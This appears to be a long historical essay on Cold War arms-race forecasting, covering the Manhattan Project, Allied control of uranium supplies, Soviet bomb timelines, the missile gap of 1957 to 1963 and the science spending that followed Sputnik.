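By the end of 1943, long before the American bomb was ready, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the huge plants that a bomb required. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not accept this "as a final conclusion", partly because Germany reportedly had enough raw material. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June, Wellerstein notes, Stimson was describing the race in the past tense.

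The Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German papers, laboratories, uranium and physicists. In late November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured documents, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had taken the remaining people and material. According to the New York Review of Books, the German programme had about a hundred scientists. They had researched reactors but had never begun industrial production of bomb material.

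Germany's stock of uranium had been a poor guide to its progress toward a bomb. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the Germans had taken 1,200 tons of partly processed uranium from Belgium, which ruled the Congo and its mines. That was several times what the Soviet Union later needed to fill its first two reactors, but Germany had turned only some of it into metal.

The Alsos finding did little to slow the Manhattan Project. In reply to Wellerstein's article, the historian Robert Norris posted monthly spending figures from an official history. According to these figures, the project spent about $1.75 billion through August 1945, including roughly $530 million after November 1944. Monthly spending fell from a peak of $111 million in August 1944 to an average of about $59 million from December, but construction had already peaked before Goudsmit reported.

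The war with Japan was the most obvious reason to continue. Groves expected the bomb to shorten the war and save American lives, and he told Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". He wrote this when Germany was nearly beaten, so it is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 1942. Japan was also not a rival in atomic weapons. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), American intelligence made no major effort to investigate Japanese atomic work because it believed that Japan lacked the ore, the industry and enough qualified physicists.

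In the same memorandum, written more than three months before Hiroshima, Groves also set out a policy of military superiority after the war. He wrote that the United States "must maintain the leadership" in atomic energy, and he called for better bombs, more fundamental research, and American and British control of the world's available uranium and thorium.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, left in late 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and sailed on Christmas Eve. His colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. Some hoped the bomb would save lives in the war with Japan,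 and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat's story became widely known only in 1985, and his biographer Andrew Brown disputes part of it. According to Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Brown argues that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was uneasy about French physicists in the project who wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known communist. The head of the British team had reason to ease the dispute by removing anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Norris adds that Rotblat stayed eight months after the dinner, so the news about Germany explains his timing better than Groves's remark does. Brown and Wellerstein both find the remark plausible, though Wellerstein thinks it sounds a little "too perfect".

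Some historians give the Soviet Union a larger role. Turchetti cites Gar Alperovitz and Barton Bernstein, who argue that the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki to strengthen its diplomatic position rather than to end the war with Japan. Groves's memorandum shows that he was planning for post-war power by April 1945, but it does not show that this planning decided how the government used the bomb. The fear of Germany was probably essential in 1942, when the project needed money and priority over other war work. By the time that fear proved unfounded, the plants were largely built, the war with Japan continued, and Groves had a post-war lead to protect.

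### The Combined Development Trust

The richest uranium ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. In his memoirs, quoted by the blog Isegoria (2025), Groves called it the most important source of the war years. By the start of 1947 the Congo had supplied 68 per cent of the project's uranium, compared with 13 per cent from the Colorado Plateau and 11 per cent from Canada, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

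In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to obtain uranium and thorium abroad. Thorium is a heavy metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material. Groves chaired the Trust, and the United States and Britain each provided half of its $25 million. In September Belgium agreed to sell a large quantity of Congo ore immediately and to accept controls on the rest for another ten years. Groves told Stimson that the aim was to conserve American and Canadian ore. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress.

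By December 1945 the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits "wherever they might be situated", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. This American, British and Canadian committee oversaw the Trust. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo mines within ten years. In Portugal the Trust was trying to gain complete control of deposits large enough to support another country's experiments. In Travancore, an Indian princely state, mining of sand containing thorium had stopped while Britain negotiated over it.

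These actions make sense as an attempt to deny the material to others, because a government that wanted only enough ore for its own reactors would have had little reason to take them. Here the pursuit of military superiority led to competition over a resource much more directly than it did in the Anglo-Persian purchase. Helmreich's *Gathering rare ores* (1986) treats the policy as an effort to monopolise the supply of the non-communist world. But the committee could also defend it as a precaution. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson, saw no alternative until other powers gave adequate assurances.

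Commercial concerns affected the terms. The Congo company's sales agency wanted protection against a fall in the value of the currencies it would receive, so the United States agreed to pay a 15 per cent premium on its share. The partners' interests also conflicted. In July 1945 they assigned all the Trust's uranium to the United States for the rest of the war. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records that this left Britain with no reserve.

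In a letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), Groves gave the Trust's estimate of its position, counting both partners' territories and the countries that had made agreements with them.

| | Controlled by the Trust group | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing it | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits that companies could soon develop | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
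| Large, low-grade uranium deposits usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |
| World thorium supply | about 65% (India and Brazil) | about 35% |

Groves called all of these figures rough approximations. The 97 per cent referred to current output, and the share was far lower for ore still in the ground. He thought the Soviet Union could probably not use its own ore unless it "completely disregarded" the cost. Groves also assumed in the letter that a country needed a working stock of only about 100 tons of uranium and thorium to run an atomic energy project. This figure matters more than any of the percentages, because a rival could control a tiny share of the world's supply and still have that much.

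### Why the forecast failed

Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, while Szilard said six, according to the historian Michael Gordin in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves based his prediction on the shortage of ore and, according to War on the Rocks, on his doubt that Soviet industry could give its scientists the support they needed. In October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their estimate hardly changed before the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to a history published by the CIA.

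The Soviet Union had known about the British and American work for years without making a comparable effort. When Igor Kurchatov took charge of the small Soviet programme, he studied more than 200 intelligence reports on the American project. He could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he presented what he had learned as his own suggestions in seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, still felt no urgency in the summer of 1945, which a KGB officer attributed to Beria's doubts. The secret intelligence was accurate, but it had led to little spending because the leaders were not convinced by it.

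The bombing of Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds about the atomic bomb by proving that it worked. Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), dates the Soviet crash programme from the bombing. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government created a special committee to direct the work. This is some of the best evidence from any arms race for the action-reaction explanation, because the change was large and came immediately after an event abroad.

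Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. That month, Soviet physicists were searching Germany in the uniforms of secret police colonels. Oleynikov, in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), describes how two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a German firm had stored uranium in a town called Neustadt. They visited nine towns of that name before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tenth, in barrels at a leather tannery. The Soviet teams took a total of about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany. This was enough to start both their first research reactor, which needed 46 tons of uranium, and their first plutonium production reactor, which needed 150. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year.

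The Red Army also occupied Jáchymov, a mining town in Czechoslovakia that had supplied the Curies. On 23 November 1945, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, the Czechoslovak government secretly agreed to sell uranium only to the Soviet Union. Zeman suggests in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that the Belgian agreement may have been the model, since Stalin and Beria knew about it. Richer deposits lay just across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, but in August 1945 nobody knew how rich they were. Groves's letter mentioned neither country. In March 1946 Sir Charles Hambro, whom Groves had listed as the Trust's deputy chairman, asked on a business trip to Prague whether the Czechs would export their ore. They told him that exports would overburden the railways and other transport.

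Soviet officials disregarded the cost. In 1948 nearly half of the 7,966 workers at the Jáchymov uranium mines in Czechoslovakia were German prisoners of war, and by January 1950 the mines also used 3,980 convicts, about two-fifths of them political prisoners. The Soviet Union also opened its own mines, including one at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Zeman argues that the need for uranium helped persuade Stalin to bind Czechoslovakia more closely to the Soviet Union.

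Espionage shortened the work further. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on information that, according to Holloway, helped the Soviet scientists, who gave priority to copying the American plutonium bomb. The Trust was right that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and the shortage probably delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat. The mistake was to conclude from control of a large share of the world market that a Soviet bomb would take fifteen years or more.

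### Silence and secrecy

Physicists began to restrict publication of their own research before governments required it. In early 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad to withhold their results on fission, but a group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee under Gregory Breit, and journal editors sent it any paper that seemed risky to print. The government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, available from Atomic Archive, describes the scheme as very successful in preventing publication.

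Withholding research or uranium could reveal its military importance. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his own discovery about fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already obtained the main British findings, so his letter was at most one of several causes of the Soviet programme. In 1943, when the Soviet Union tried to buy uranium compounds from American firms, Groves had the order approved because, Oleynikov writes, a refusal would have revealed how much the United States cared about uranium. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

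The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. Its "restricted data" rule made secret all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, even for civilian use, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The rule applied without an official having to classify anything, no matter who had done the research. The act also shut out Britain, which had helped to start the bomb project. The CIA later observed that the act helped to keep British and American intelligence work apart by limiting much atomic information to cleared Americans.

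The war had produced a great deal of knowledge in a short time. In 1942 the project's leaders committed to three large plants using different methods because they expected at least one to fail, but all three worked. Engineers had also learned to run large reactors and to separate plutonium chemically from uranium. Groves wanted to apply this knowledge to ship engines, electricity and medicine after the war. The Smyth Report, which the government released within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, made much of the basic physics public but left out the engineering.

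An analysis from the end of 1945, held by ICAAD, argued that withholding scientific results would mainly force foreign scientists to repeat work already done. The harder steps were manufacturing the material and designing the bomb. Fuchs had already reduced the value of keeping even those steps secret from the Soviet Union. Secrecy also withheld information from scientists in friendly countries and from most Americans who might have questioned the official forecasts. Groves wanted his ore figures hidden even from American citizens, in case they tried to profit from them. A Texas National Security Review discussion of later work by Houghton attributes the failure to foresee the Soviet test partly to the exclusion of trained scientists from intelligence and to reliance on officials such as Groves.

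David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and his colleagues tried several times between 1947 and 1950 to rewrite the secrecy rules. Wellerstein attributes their failure mainly to the Soviet test, the debate over the hydrogen bomb and the exposure of Fuchs, which came within a few months of one another.

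## The missile gap, 1957–1963

General Groves had expected the Soviet atomic bomb much later than it came. In the decade after the first Soviet test, American forecasters more often overestimated the Soviet Union. In the mid-1950s many of them believed that it was building a large fleet of long-range bombers and would overtake the United States, a belief known as the bomber gap. The fleet never appeared. The September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists about 150 Soviet heavy bombers, at a time when the United States had more than 550 B-52s. By then the worry had moved to missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA studies and documents, describes how this change came even as analysts were disproving the bomber gap.

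The missile gap was the same kind of belief about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead between the superpowers. This case is an unusually good test because the claim was false, American officials learned this at a known date, and they recorded in secret why they kept buying missiles afterwards.

### The forecasts and the missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had a very high priority and might be a crash effort. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA then expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, while Air Force intelligence expected 500. The first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960, and the Soviet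 Union had deployed only two by the end of that year.

The later forecasts in the table below come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history that CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter wrote for the agency in the early 1970s. It counts four Soviet launchers in mid-1960 instead of two, a small difference beside forecasts in the hundreds.

| Forecast made | Forecast for | CIA or majority of agencies | Air Force | Actual |
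|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | 2–4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

The CIA was also badly wrong, though less so than the Air Force. Even in June 1961, most agencies thought the Soviet Union already had at least twelve times as many ICBMs as it did.

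### How the error arose

The missile that the Soviet Union tested in 1957, which Americans called the SS-6, flew well and made an excellent space rocket, but it was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, crews could not leave its very cold liquid fuel in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of supporting equipment. The Soviet government therefore decided to deploy very few. American analysts did not know about this decision, and when they saw the tests continue, they assumed that large-scale deployment would follow.

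Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles was not so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

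Soviet secrecy left the Americans with few ways to check whether the gap existed. Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and the CIA's U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of it. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for an arms control agreement. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

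This absence of evidence should have counted for more. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had found any sign of them. But Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the Air Force could always answer that the missiles might be in territory the U-2 had not yet photographed. To refute this, the CIA would have had to photograph almost every place where the Soviet Union could have put a missile.

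Many of the forecasts were also worst-case estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and politicians compared these figures with the number the United States planned to build. In 1959 Neil McElroy, then defence secretary, said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the estimates now reflected what the Soviet Union intended to do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

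Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, replied that his analysts also had better evidence. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to conduct 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but the Soviets had conducted only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Even so, the new forecasts involved a good deal of guesswork. Analysts reached the low figures by assuming that one factory was making the missiles, and the high figures by assuming two.

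The Air Force disagreed with other intelligence agencies about Soviet aims as well as Soviet production capacity. General James Walsh, its intelligence chief, believed the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, not just enough missiles to deter an attack. If he was right, it made sense to expect a much larger force. His colleagues in other agencies thought cost and risk would hold the Soviet Union back.

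The Air Force had a financial interest in estimates of Soviet missile strength, because it would operate the American ICBMs that Congress bought in response. In the 1950s government directives gave the armed services the main responsibility for military intelligence and limited what the CIA could do. The services therefore estimated the threats that justified their own budgets. In August 1960 the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to one estimate, and Parkinson and Potter observe that these footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

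The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, made the lowest forecasts. These were the closest to the truth, but they also helped the two services argue for their own budgets, so their accuracy does not show that the services were more objective. McNamara later said in a recorded interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the Air Force had misread limited evidence in good faith. The evidence of who stood to gain from the high estimates is much clearer than the evidence of deliberate deception.

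### How intelligence corrected the claim

The controversy led directly to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, on which Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The flight could have settled much of the argument, but Soviet forces shot him down before he reached the sites. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

Satellites took over that August, when the secret Corona programme, which Eisenhower had approved in February 1958, returned its first usable film. According to Bird and Bird, this one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but satellites could cover the vast areas where the Air Force thought the missiles might be. The first film did not show whether the Soviet Union had deployed ICBMs, and in October the head of the CIA's missile task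 force reported that he could not yet foresee a major breakthrough. The next mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

In October 1960 a new Soviet missile, the SS-7, exploded during launch, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. As CIA analysts pieced the story together over the following months, they realised that the Soviet Union was already moving to a second generation of missiles. All the earlier forecasts had assumed that it would deploy the SS-6 widely, and this discovery weakened that assumption.

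In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when almost none existed, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Satellite photographs taken in June and July showed two ICBM complexes under construction or in use. On 21 September, using both the photographs and Penkovsky's reports, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, with only the Air Force dissenting.

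Intelligence therefore corrected the missile gap claim, but only after four years and with a technology that did not exist when the claim arose. The photographs, which were the most valuable new knowledge, remained highly classified. The public learned the result four days after the estimate, from a leak reported by Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had done much to promote the claim.

### What the false claim paid for

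Eisenhower heard warnings from his own advisers as well as from his opponents. He had asked a committee first chaired by Rowan Gaither for a second opinion on early warning and the protection of civilians. The committee delivered its secret report in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. According to *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, the committee concluded that the United States could not defend itself with any degree of success against a surprise nuclear attack. It urged the government to strengthen civil and continental defences and to expand its striking forces faster. These conclusions soon reached the newspapers.

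The president partly gave way. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet launches of 1957 led the government to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, in addition to new spending on science and education. One of these weapons was the Minuteman missile, whose solid fuel allowed the Air Force to keep it ready to fire in underground silos. Time's *The Second Generation* described a plan for 3,000 to 4,000 of these missiles.

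Eisenhower's government refused to fill the supposed gap with Atlas and Titan, the first American ICBMs. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that the government planned to skip part of that generation and rely on bombers until better missiles were ready. McElroy argued that the United States could still retaliate with its bombers, so having fewer missiles for a few years would not weaken deterrence. Some missile specialists wanted to build more Atlases immediately, but according to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*, they had not yet persuaded even the Air Force's commanders.

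Eisenhower's restraint looks sound in retrospect. The United States had an operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never fell behind in the number deployed. His restraint also shows that an alarming claim did not automatically bring in all the money its supporters wanted, though the claim did give his opponents a powerful argument.

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said repeatedly that the Soviet Union was moving ahead in missiles. Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Day shows that Kennedy did know the secret estimates, contrary to a common claim. But he would not have learned from the briefing that the gap was imaginary, since a week later the CIA was still predicting 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Kennedy preferred the even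 higher Air Force figures, and he implied that a new government could quickly change the balance.

McNamara made the missile gap his first priority when he took office in January 1961. Within about four weeks, he and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had concluded that the gap was in favour of the United States. McNamara told reporters this at a meeting he thought was off the record. The story appeared in that afternoon's paper, and Republicans suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the country hold the election again.

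### Why the missiles kept coming

Even so, the new government did not cut back. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara, describes how McNamara and Kennedy looked for quick ways to repair the supposed gap when they took office. They decided to speed up production of Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. They also had reason to want Polaris however many missiles the Soviets had, because American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack on their bases and submarines at sea were much harder to destroy.

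In his September 1961 memorandum, McNamara proposed a force of 900 Minutemen in silos, 100 on railway cars and 656 Polaris missiles by 1967. Older ICBMs brought the total to 1,887 missiles. By his figures, the United States had 42 ICBMs and 80 Polaris missiles at the time, and the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBMs. He expected the Soviet force to reach 200 to 400 by mid-1964. Even if the Air Force's highest forecast was right, the two countries would then have about 850 ICBMs each, and the United States would be far ahead in other nuclear weapons.

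McNamara argued that the United States had to be able to destroy Soviet cities after absorbing an attack. He also wanted it to be able to strike back at Soviet bases to limit further damage. He thought a large Soviet lead in ICBMs would make Soviet leaders more aggressive. Future Soviet numbers were uncertain, partly because they depended on decisions Soviet leaders had not yet made, so he wanted a margin. If the most likely forecasts were right, he wrote, the proposed forces could give the United States "a substantial military superiority" even after a Soviet attack.

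The proposal was much smaller than what the services wanted. The Air Force asked for 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 on railway cars by 1967, and the combined service plans would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara rejected them because he thought the extra missiles would destroy few extra targets. His tables fully supported this for cities, since either force would have destroyed 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities in the middle case for 1967. But the larger force did much better against military targets in the pessimistic case, destroying 97 per cent of unprotected ICBM sites compared with 43 per cent for McNamara's force. The right number of missiles therefore depended on how much the United States wanted to be able to disarm the Soviet Union, and a much more accurate count of Soviet missiles would not have settled that.

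McNamara refused to seek a full first-strike capability, meaning forces strong enough to destroy almost all Soviet nuclear weapons before they could be used. He thought it was probably impossible and likely to provoke an arms race. The Air Force continued to press for a "counterforce" that could attack Soviet weapons. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that Air Force supporters were already arguing for one in 1961. By 1962, Shapley writes, the military was using McNamara's own plans for attacking Soviet bases to justify further increases, just as he realised that the build-up had to stop.

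General Maxwell Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) summarised a review of the proposed forces by senior White House and State Department officials. Most of them thought that the forces "exceed requirements that can be justified on purely military grounds", especially given the latest intelligence. They questioned whether the country needed 41 Polaris submarines when the 29 already approved could threaten about 150 Soviet cities. They also warned that the public had come to think that safety required ever more missiles, and that the government would have to work hard to change this attitude.

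The government had already ordered 600 Minutemen and 29 submarines when the estimates fell that September. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines. Cancelling the early orders would have been harder than not placing them. But the false estimate cannot explain the other 400 Minutemen and 12 submarines, which the government ordered after the White House knew that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs.

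The clearest evidence on these later missiles is an October 1963 note by Carl Kaysen, a White House national security official, which the State Department has since published. Kaysen compared the Pentagon's proposals over three years. In 1961 McNamara justified the force mainly by the need to attack Soviet weapons, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by "assured destruction", the ability to devastate Soviet society after any attack. Over the same period, the number of high-urgency Soviet targets on the Pentagon's list fell from 1,225 to 750, but the proposed number of American missiles stayed close to 2,000.

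Kaysen suspected that the figures were the minimum the armed services would accept, though he called this only one way to interpret them. He also thought that cutting 250 Minuteman missiles would save little money in the next budget and would give an opening to "Goldwaterism", after Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator who wanted a stronger military. He expected the Pentagon to answer his criticism by giving new reasons for the same numbers.

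His note also shows how worst-case reasoning can justify a force of almost any size. To defend 1,200 Minutemen instead of 950, the Pentagon assumed that six things would go wrong together, including better Soviet defences and less reliable American missiles. If the six were independent and each had a one-in-two chance, which Kaysen considered generous, the chance of all six happening would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Kaysen later said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a recorded interview, that the standard for deterrence was somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knew whether threatening to kill 15 or 25 per cent of a population was enough to deter its government.

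The budget director, Kermit Gordon, made a similar case in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963). The Pentagon wanted to be able to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after an attack. It calculated that the United States could do this without any Minutemen in expected conditions, and that 950 would almost be enough in pessimistic ones. Gordon still proposed only slowing the programme. One of the arguments he had to answer was that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget without a further increase in strategic forces.

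Exposing the missile gap as false had some restraining effect. McNamara held the services far below their requests and planned to cut annual spending on strategic forces from $9.3 billion in fiscal 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967, although spending would have fallen somewhat anyway once the missiles were in place. The false claim probably helped to start or speed up several programmes after 1957, and fear of being outnumbered was still part of the reasoning in 1961. But the final size of the force owed more to bargaining with the services, political caution and a desire to stay ahead. Technology also influenced the choice of weapons. McNamara preferred missiles to bombers because they were faster and no defence could stop them, and he could buy 250 Minutemen for the five-year cost of one wing of B-52s with its tankers and air-launched missiles.

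In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara still argued that security required the United States to assume a "worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. He also estimated that 400 of the more than 2,200 weapons the United States kept on alert could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

### The Soviet reaction

The new intelligence also exposed Khrushchev's bluff. In the autumn of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Gilpatric publicly acknowledged the American lead in a speech, according to The American Prospect. Khrushchev could no longer count on his opponents believing he had the stronger missile force.

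In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. He said in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. The second motive fits the timing and the small number of Soviet ICBMs. But he was writing years later about a failed policy, so his account cannot show how much the exposure of Soviet weakness influenced the decision.

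The link to the Soviet build-up later in the decade is even less certain. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963. A few years later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 by fiscal 1968, more than the 514 to 582 in the agencies' 1965 estimate. American intelligence had predicted too many Soviet missiles for years, but its 1965 estimate was too low.

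Some of this growth would have happened without Kennedy's missiles. The Soviet Union was testing the SS-7 before he took office, and Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that large numbers would come. The later missiles may have been a response to the American build-up. Kennedy's advisers had raised that possibility in November 1961 but admitted they could not analyse it with any confidence. Kaysen doubted that a few hundred more or fewer American missiles would affect Soviet decisions much. If he underestimated the effect, the mistaken forecasts of the 1950s helped to produce the large Soviet force they had predicted, but a decade later. McNamara had been telling the public that the United States had three or four times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and would keep that lead. As the Soviet programme accelerated, a newspaper report, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, reported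 that he now promised only a "substantial" advantage.

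## Sputnik and military money in American science

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a satellite that carried no weapon but contributed greatly to the missile gap controversy. Within a year Congress created a space agency and a large education programme, and more than tripled the budget of the main civilian agency for basic research. Supporters defended much of this spending as a response to a military threat, although Eisenhower and several of his advisers did not think Sputnik had increased the threat.

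### What Sputnik showed

Sputnik was a metal ball 23 inches across that weighed 184 pounds. It carried a radio transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks, but no scientific instruments. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) describes how Soviet engineers put aside a more advanced design and built this one in a month to get into space before the Americans.

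The launch proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, since Sputnik was far heavier than the 3.5-pound satellite planned for Vanguard, the American project. But it did not show whether Soviet missiles could hit their targets or how many there were. American officials already knew about the Soviet ICBM test in August, so they learned little new about the rocket. Eisenhower's chief of staff asked the head of the National Science Foundation whether the launch gave any reason to change American missile research, and he said it did not.

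The Army had a rocket that could have launched a satellite in 1956, the year before Sputnik, so the Soviet launch did not prove that American engineers were behind. Eisenhower preferred Vanguard, which used technology from a Navy research rocket, partly because he wanted the first American satellite to look scientific. The CIA was secretly developing spy satellites, and a harmless scientific one would help establish the right to fly over other countries. Sputnik set that precedent instead, which helped clear the way for the Corona spy satellites. Their photographs later disproved the missile gap.

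In 1955 the CIA had predicted that the first nation to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige". The American public was calmer than many politicians assumed. In a Gallup poll about a week after Sputnik's launch, only half said they were surprised that the Soviets had been first, and 61 per cent expected satellites to serve good purposes. But George Reedy, an aide to the Democratic senator Lyndon Johnson, thought the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water", and Johnson held highly public Senate hearings on whether the country was prepared.

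### What Congress paid for

The main responses to Sputnik came within about a year. The Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) at first ran military space projects, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) took charge of civilian ones. The NASA budgets in the table come from *Moonshot*, by Kantor and Whalley (2023).

| Response | Date | Money | What existed before Sputnik |
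|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defence budget | Early 1958 | $1.3 billion | Missile programmes in all three services |
| ARPA | February 1958 | About $520 million to start | Separate space projects in the services |
| NASA | Law passed July 1958 | $744 million in 1961, $5.9 billion in 1966 | A federal aeronautics agency, founded in 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Education bills that had failed in the House |
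| National Science Foundation | Fiscal 1959 | $134 million, up from $40 million in 1958 | A budget that had already grown from $16 million in 1956 |

Eisenhower admitted that two-thirds of the extra defence money, nearly $900 million, was "more to stabilize public opinion" than to meet a real military need. He had also wanted to leave the space program to the Defense Department, where he expected tighter control of costs. He accepted a separate civilian agency after advisers argued that it would do more for science and for American prestige.

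The education act is the clearest case of supporters using Sputnik to advance an older proposal. The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in three successive Congresses, but all had failed in the House. After the launch, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the responsible Senate committee, suggested to its chairman that a bill might pass if they called it a defence measure. The resulting act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Scientists had also been campaigning for better science lessons before 1957. According to the magazine Astronomy, high schools had concentrated on everyday applications such as nutrition and household appliances, while scientists wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data.

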